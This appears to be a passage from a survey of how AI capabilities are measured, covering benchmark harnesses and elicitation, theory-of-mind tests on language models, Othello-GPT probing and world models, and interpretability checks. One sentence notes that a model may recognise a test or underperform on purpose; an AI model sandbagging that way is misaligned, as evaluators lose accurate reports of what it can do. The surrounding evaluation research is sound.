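|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises long histories to save space. OpenAI had argued for these two features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the features raised the score of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Without them, the model had to work out the game again before every action, and it eventually lost access to its oldest moves.

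TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is sceptical because an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. It also objects to press reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model with the settings its users get. Astra's developers designed it to keep its earlier reasoning. People playing the games remember their plan from one move to the next, so removing Astra's earlier reasoning adds a demand that human players do not face.

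The higher score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter preserves what the model has worked out and does not supply the rules. The extra features do not guarantee success, since Sol had them and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but it still does not measure the model alone, because its rules about memory also affect the result.

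ARC Prize now reports both scores. It also tried a third setup in which Astra could write and run code, which the model used to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. It does not claim that any of the scores shows artificial general intelligence.

### Harnesses, settings and providers

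Large differences between test setups also occur on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI compared the effects of several of evaluators' choices in a newsletter on why benchmarking is hard. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives approximate scores by provider from Epoch's charts.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
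| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | From 74% to 80% |
| Programming interface | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points, by the company's own figures |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | From below 40% to about 80% |

The difference in the third row may be due to chance. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and Epoch found no significant difference between the settings.

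The differences between hosting companies are large, and many have nothing to do with the model's abilities. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers to show their effect. Anthropic describes a similar problem with coding agents, where a brief spike in memory use can make the test machine kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. An evaluator who looks only at the final score might mistake any of these faults for a lack of knowledge or skill.

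### How hard the evaluators tried

*Elicitation* is the effort that evaluators make to get a system to show the best performance it is capable of. They can try different prompts, allow more attempts or more working, supply tools, or train the model a little further. Each can make a large difference:

- Raju and Netrapalli reduced errors on repetitive tasks by changing the prompt.
- In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models that could check their work and correct it gained between 4.8 and 30 percentage points over a single direct answer. The gain was smallest for models that already reasoned at length.
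- *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models solved 88% of a set of reasoning problems with many successive steps when they could run code, but 1% when they could not.
- Further training can let older models catch up with newer ones, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

Training is the hardest of these to interpret because, unless it is very light, it may teach the model a new skill instead of bringing out an existing one. The difference may matter little to an evaluator worried about misuse, since someone else could train the model the same way.

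Evaluators who report a negative result should therefore say what they tried. If a model fails all of 25 independent attempts, they can rule out a success rate above about 11% with 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 25 only one time in 20. After ten failures in ten attempts, they can rule out only rates above 26%. Both limits apply only to the prompt, tools and answer length that the evaluators used. Other people can check and try to improve on a result such as "no success in 25 attempts, without tools and with at most 64,000 tokens", which is a much narrower claim than "the model cannot plan".

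A model may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, so even careful elicitation can produce a score that is too low.

### When to stop making excuses

Someone who believes that a model has a capacity can always blame a failed test on an untried prompt, and then no result could count against the claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both reading human abilities into a model's output too easily and dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a human way.

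An excuse for a failed test is reasonable if it names a cause that researchers can remove. Lawsen's objection to River Crossing held up, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once the puzzles had solutions. His explanation for the Tower of Hanoi held up less well, because the model still failed at eight discs when it had to list only a few moves at a time. Anyone who still claims the model can solve that puzzle unaided needs a different explanation for the failure and a way to test it.

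A good explanation of why a model failed a test despite having the capacity should also predict which tasks the model will fail. An appeal to "noise" that fitted any pattern of errors would explain nothing. Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives the rate at which accuracy should drop as a task gets longer, so it can be tested, and its prediction was wrong in one of their experiments.

The help that evaluators give a model must not do the task for it. If a harness includes a program that solves mazes, success in a maze is no longer evidence that the model can solve mazes itself. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same help to a weaker model known to lack the capacity. If the weaker model does equally well, the help probably accounts for the success.

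## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. The term dates from 1978, when two psychologists asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers now test language models for it, mostly with stories that psychologists wrote for young children.

### The false-belief task

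The best-known test is the *false-belief task*. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. A child taking the test has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate. In the other common version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The right answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket when he comes home.

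The task works only if Sam's belief is false. If the label were correct, a child could answer correctly by reporting what is in the bag, without considering Sam. Children who do not yet understand that beliefs can be wrong tend to say "popcorn", and they usually start to answer correctly at about age four. A correct answer is therefore much more likely from a child who can distinguish Sam's belief from the facts, unless a simpler strategy also produces it.

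### Forty new tasks and eight small changes

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a preprint suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. To avoid tasks the models could have memorised, he had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new ones. A version of GPT-3.5 called davinci-003 solved 90% of them.

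Later that month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, slightly changed two of the stories so that the usual answer became wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it nearly every time.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
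| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on details that should not matter. When the prompt was about which snack Sam was delighted to have found, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn a probability of 58% for the transparent bag. Adding a space before one sentence made chocolate the more likely answer again.

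Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

In a revised version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) replied that a few chosen examples do not show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency. But he also made his own test much stricter. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of all four, for example with the contents and label swapped. A model had to complete two sentences about each story, one about the facts and one about the belief, and it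 solved the task only if all 16 answers were right.

The true-belief stories matter because a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would pass every false-belief story and fail these. The revised wording alone lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief stories lowered it to 20%. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% with both changes, which is about how six-year-olds scored in earlier studies. Kosinski's own figures support Ullman's doubts about the older model, but they show that GPT-4 was not just assuming that everyone is mistaken.

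The size of the gap between the two models is harder to interpret. If errors fell at random, a model that got 90% of the sentences right would solve 19% of the tasks, while one that got 98% right would solve 72%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore look like a suddenly gained ability. The comparison with children is also inexact, because studies of children rarely use such strict scoring.

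### Comparing models with 1,907 people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B five kinds of test, each in 15 separate chats. They gave the same tests to 250 people, and another 1,657 people took part in follow-up experiments. Nearly all the people passed the false-belief stories, as did all three models. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and a set of stories about things like lies and misunderstandings. It did worse only at recognising a *faux pas*, a remark that someone makes without realising it will hurt. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall, did better than people only on the *faux pas* test.

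In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that there was not enough information to tell. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every story right. It could make the inference but did not give it as an answer to the original question, so its original score understated its ability.

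LLaMA2's score overstated its ability. The key question was whether the speaker knew something, and the right answer was always no, so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get full marks. The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, which suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did, or gave no indication. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2 answered much the same when the story suggested that the speaker knew as when it gave no indication.

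Strachan and colleagues also repeated Ullman's changes to the false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly again, but so did people, who failed half of the altered versions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly worse than people. Even so, people's failures weaken the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. If people with the ability fail a story half the time, a system without it can be at most twice as likely to fail.

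Altered stories can be harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs. They are often longer, and some require knowledge of physical things like glass. Readers also expect every sentence in a story to matter. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend testing people on every altered item and adding control questions that check the other skills the item requires.

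Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time to find the cause of the failures. Their results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski's suspicion about transparency. But working out what a person knows from what they can see is also part of theory of mind, so the failure is not purely about physics.

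### The gaming problem

Kosinski argued that if language models pass the tests, either they have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it, even in children. Ullman disagrees because a test can be valid for children but not for models. Children encounter far less language than models do, and there are independent reasons to think children's minds work differently from models.

A language model learns from text written by people who have a theory of mind. In that text, characters who miss an event go on acting as if it had not happened, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce this pattern. The training data already contain the behaviour the test measures. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the *gaming problem*, although the model need not intend to cheat.

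The gaming problem is broader than contamination. New stories prevent a model from reciting an answer, but they usually keep the familiar plot in which someone leaves and something moves. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that developers train models on feedback from people who have a theory of mind. They recommend tasks with a completely different structure from those in the literature, not just new names and objects. They also suggest training older models on theory-of-mind tasks. If the older models' scores rose sharply, this would show that patterns in the data could explain success without any advance in the models.

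Kosinski replies that learning from stories does not rule out theory of mind in a model, because children seem to develop it partly through language too. People with very little early exposure to language develop theory of mind late. He also argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to the true-belief and reversed stories. He is right that an ability learned from text can be genuine. The gaming problem makes a pass weaker evidence of the ability, but does not suggest that the ability is missing.

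### Potemkin understanding

Tests of concepts have a similar problem. A teacher who hears a student define a concept correctly will often assume that the student can use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use the term *keystone questions* for questions that justify this assumption in people. They report that language models can answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept, and they name this failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model might explain correctly what a false belief is and then misidentify which character has one. They measure how often a model misapplies a concept after defining it correctly.

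Asking a model to classify examples of a concept it has defined is a useful check because a definition is easy to copy from a textbook, whereas examples vary endlessly. But anyone would make some errors. Suppose a model defines a concept correctly and then misclassifies 20% of examples. Guessing would give 50% errors, so the model has clearly learned something about the concept. If people who can give the definition misclassify 15%, the model does only slightly worse than they do. The measure therefore needs a human comparison on the same examples, as well as checks that the errors do not come from the format or from ambiguous examples. Without these, a high error rate shows that a correct definition is a poor guide to what the model can do with the concept, but not that the model has no understanding of it.

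### Behaviour, computation and adapting to others

People who agree on the test results can still disagree about whether a model has a theory of mind, because they mean different things by the term. On one view, having a theory of mind just means succeeding consistently across enough situations. Kosinski is sympathetic to this view and cites Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can judge whether anyone else thinks only by their behaviour.

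Kosinski also imagines replacing every neuron in a person's brain with a tiny room whose operator follows instructions that exactly reproduce what the neuron did. He thinks the resulting brain would still understand other minds, although none of the operators would need to. If so, a network can have a theory of mind even if none of its parts does. But the imagined brain copies the original's inner workings as well as its behaviour, so the example supports the claim that a machine could have a theory of mind without supporting the claim that the right behaviour is enough to have one.

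Hu and colleagues think evaluators should care about the computation that produces the answers. They compare the false-belief task to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for animals.

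Psychologists do not agree on the computation people use, which is a difficulty for this view. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine what they themselves would do, or respond more directly to visible cues. Until this is settled, nobody can fully check whether a model uses the same computation. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid the problem by testing only for a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often disagreed with its conclusions about what they believed. This is better evidence than a single score, because a system with one consistent model should do equally well on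 both tasks. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish between predicting what someone will do and adapting to them. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model may predict "rock" when asked but still fail to play paper. A test made up only of questions about characters in stories would not detect this failure.

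Persuasion often requires acting on what someone else believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to give someone a particular belief. The differences it reports on false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one model could therefore do more than answer questions about beliefs, although creating a belief in someone is different from adjusting to a partner over time.

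### Do altered stories still defeat newer models?

The studies from 2023 and 2024 tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer ones, mostly reasoning models. Because Ullman's stories were public, the researchers took seven of his changes and wrote two new stories for each. A model got full marks for a correct answer with a sound explanation, and could get half marks if it corrected itself when asked why.

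In four of the stories, an object moves while its owner is away, but the owner can see it when they return because the containers are transparent or the object is on top of them. The table separates these from the other ten.

| Model | Object moved but visible (4 stories) | Other changes (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
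| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

Most of the changes that caused GPT-3.5 to fail no longer cause these models to fail. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the remaining four stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. The models mostly answered correctly when a story about a misleading label involved a transparent container, so a lack of knowledge about transparency does not fully explain the difficulty.

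The models may instead be following the plot of the familiar false-belief story. In one of the four stories, Claude called the situation a "classic false belief task" and concluded that the owner would look where he had left the object. That answer is not obviously wrong if the question is about where he would look first, before glancing around the room. Ullman had found, however, that GPT-3.5 still failed when the story said that John looked around carefully. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on their new stories, so it is unclear how many would give the expected answer.

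The improvement on the other ten stories could come from a better ability to track beliefs or from training on altered stories. Ullman had apologised to future researchers because publishing his examples would let developers train on them. Hu and colleagues call this "training away", where a model learns each published exception while its general method stays the same.

Two results suggest that training on Ullman's published changes is not the whole explanation. He published them all together, so training on them should also have helped with the visible objects. Claude also did better with reasoning than without it, although both settings presumably draw on much the same training data. With so few stories, neither result is conclusive. De Haan and colleagues attribute the gain to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

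Results on larger benchmarks are less reassuring. De Haan and colleagues also report results from an earlier study that used reworded false-belief and true-belief stories.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
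| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini got nearly every false-belief story right, but its average score did not improve, apparently because it had become more likely to conclude that characters were mistaken even when they were not. Pang and colleagues had predicted that explicit training on false-belief tasks would produce this error, although ambiguous stories could also produce it. The larger o1, by contrast, had a higher average than GPT-4o and also did better on a test about conversations in which some characters miss part of what others say.

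All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether models released in 2026 still fail on altered stories. A pass by a newer model would be more convincing if the model also recognised true beliefs, and if people had taken the same test. Researchers could also train two copies of an open model on the same data, but leave every altered story out of one copy's data. If that copy did as well as the other on new kinds of alteration, training on altered stories could not explain its success.

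## Internal models of the world: Othello moves and planetary orbits

Researchers can train networks on small artificial worlds whose rules are known exactly, unlike the way people understand other minds. If a network learns to predict moves in a board game, for example, they can check whether it keeps track of the board or has only learned which moves tend to follow which. A *world model* is an internal representation of the process that produces the data.

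### Probes and control tasks

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. To look for grammar in a language model, they might record its activations for thousands of words, train a probe to predict each word's part of speech, and test it on new sentences.

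An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to compute the property, but the probe may be computing it, not the network. The network may also never use the information. Clever Hans could see the numerals on the cards, so a probe trained on signals from his eyes could probably have read them, but his answers did not depend on them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word a random tag from a list of 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

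selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

In tests on ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo because that probe was almost as accurate on grammar but much worse at memorising.

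Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors.

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe was hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network. But it was much worse at memorising words from the second layer, so its accuracy there probably depended more on grammar that ELMo had learned.

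Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag is always the same, so the control rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe and how easily it can recognise words from the activations. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on one network than for comparing networks.

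Researchers can also design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success on a question from a model's internal state. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

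Even a perfect control would show only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene on it.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small GPT network trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello, each made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns to place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network's only task was to predict the next move. Its training data consisted of lists of squares, such as "C5, D6", with no rules or description of the board.

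On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a second copy without any games that opened with C5, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

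| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network beat the 47% because even random weights preserve some information about which squares players have used. On that network, the more powerful probe was barely better than the linear one, so the powerful probe could not work out the board by itself. Training must have made the colours much easier to read.

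Li and colleagues then chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in several layers until the probe read it as black. If the network uses this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. When the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

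The average number of errors was 0.12 with the edited activations, compared with 2.68 with the unedited ones. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move and once as the legal move it displaced, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have memorised which moves follow from those boards. This is close to the evidence that Borsboom and colleagues' causal account requires, because changing the supposed cause changed the answers as predicted.

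### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes could read the board from the network when they were trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6% accurate. Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white had reached only 75%, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

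The network encodes a black disc as "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to reverse this mapping on every other move, which a linear probe can't do. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the network may encode it in a different form.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

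However, the network seems to use other methods alongside the board. From about the middle of the game, the right legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, increasingly often as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal. But edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

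### A collection of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that the network probably works out the board and the moves by combining many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are both occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers correct it.

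To study how the model gets from the board to its moves, the researchers identified 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Across three of the layers, 75.2% of these patterns had an individual neuron that detected them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5% but barely affected the other squares. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons had been suppressing it.

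Readers replied in the comments that local rules and an algorithm may be the same thing here. A program that checks moves one after another would look like many unrelated checks if a computer ran them all at once. The obvious way to work out the board also takes up to 60 steps, one per move, while the network has only eight layers. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

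Othello defines a legal move through separate checks along separate lines, so finding local rules in the network does not show that it lacks a board model. Whether those rules fail in unusual positions matters more. Li and colleagues' tests with impossible boards are good evidence that the step from board to moves does not fail in such positions. They are weaker evidence about the step from past moves to board, because the researchers wrote in the changed square directly rather than having the network work it out from past moves.

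Later studies have looked for similar representations in other networks:

- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. This strengthens the evidence that the board is present but is not a test of whether the models use it.
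- Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and depends on them in some positions. A network can therefore learn more than rules about the current position.
- *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compares networks that solve a puzzle cube. Edits to the represented cube changed the chosen move more often in networks that had explicitly learned to track the cube, so networks can differ in how much they rely on such information.

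### Planetary orbits and new tasks

A network may use a representation for the task it was trained on and still not use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, which also applies to many other problems:

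F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Kepler's method could predict positions that well too, so they needed a test that would distinguish it from Newton's law.

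Their *inductive-bias probe* tests what a network learns from a small amount of new data. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Suppose that researchers give each board a random label of 0 or 1 and train the network further on 100 labelled examples. If it relies on the board, it should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and measure

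respect for state = how often predictions agree when the boards are the same

distinction of state = 1 − how often predictions agree when the boards differ

Both measures are necessary because a network that always output 0 would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish one board from another. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that a score of 0 is uninformative and a score of 1 is perfect.

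For the planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were simple functions of these. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle" with direct access to the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. The program recovered Newton's law all five times when it was given the oracle's predictions instead.

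This is strong evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to the new task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network had a separate law for each sample. The evidence for that is weaker, because a formula search may return a different strange formula each time if the predictions follow no simple law.

### Present but not favoured

One could reply that the network had the right structure but that further training, known as fine-tuning, led it to fit the examples in some other way. Vafa and colleagues' own Othello results give this reply some support. The table compares two transformers, the type of network used in language models. One had learned to predict moves before it was trained on the new tasks, and the other started those tasks from random weights.

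| Test | Trained on moves | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for state | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Distinction of state | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 96.5% | 85.5% |

Learning to predict moves had not helped by the first two measures, but it greatly improved accuracy on new questions about the board, so the network must have learned something useful about it. The results probably differ in part because random labels have no simple relation to individual squares. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to treat two boards alike if they differ by one disc, which lowers its score for distinguishing them but is sensible for counting discs.

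Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often still had the correct legal moves. This fits the original training, which never required the networks to tell such boards apart.

The researchers also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can presumably state Newton's law, so they probably had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it.

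The orbit network may have had a more basic problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the network's bin representations accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

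They trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding random noise to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network received. The table shows how much of the variation in each kind of quantity a linear probe could account for.

| Past positions available | Newton's forces | Shape of Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

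With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, it has too little information to do this reliably by fitting a curve, but it can use the approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration comes from the force, so the network has to work out something equivalent to the force. However, by the same equation, a weighted sum of the two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next gives roughly the acceleration. If the network represents all three positions, the probe could therefore recover the acceleration even if the network never calculated a force. This explains less well how the probe also found the total size of the force. Editing the represented force would be a better test of whether the network uses it.

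The networks given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so the better predictors had less Newtonian representations. Kepler's ellipses are a real structure in the data, and a network that uses them has learned more than a list of past orbits. But it would be a poor choice for a task that requires calculating forces, and its accuracy on orbits would not show this.

### Interpretability tools on random networks

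Researchers who use probes have to decide in advance what to look for. With a chatbot they often don't know, so many use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the chatbot's activations from a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

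Language models can do this for thousands of features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the usual method to single neurons. GPT-4o-mini describes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 87% for a network designed to be easy to interpret and 57% for a small ordinary one, while guessing would give 50%.

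A high score shows that the description predicts when the neuron or feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature in training or uses it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, features from the random networks got similar scores to features from the trained ones.

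A random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. The untrained Othello network also preserved some information about the board.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained network but fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values.

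| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Researchers tested the autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered at most 9% of the features. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

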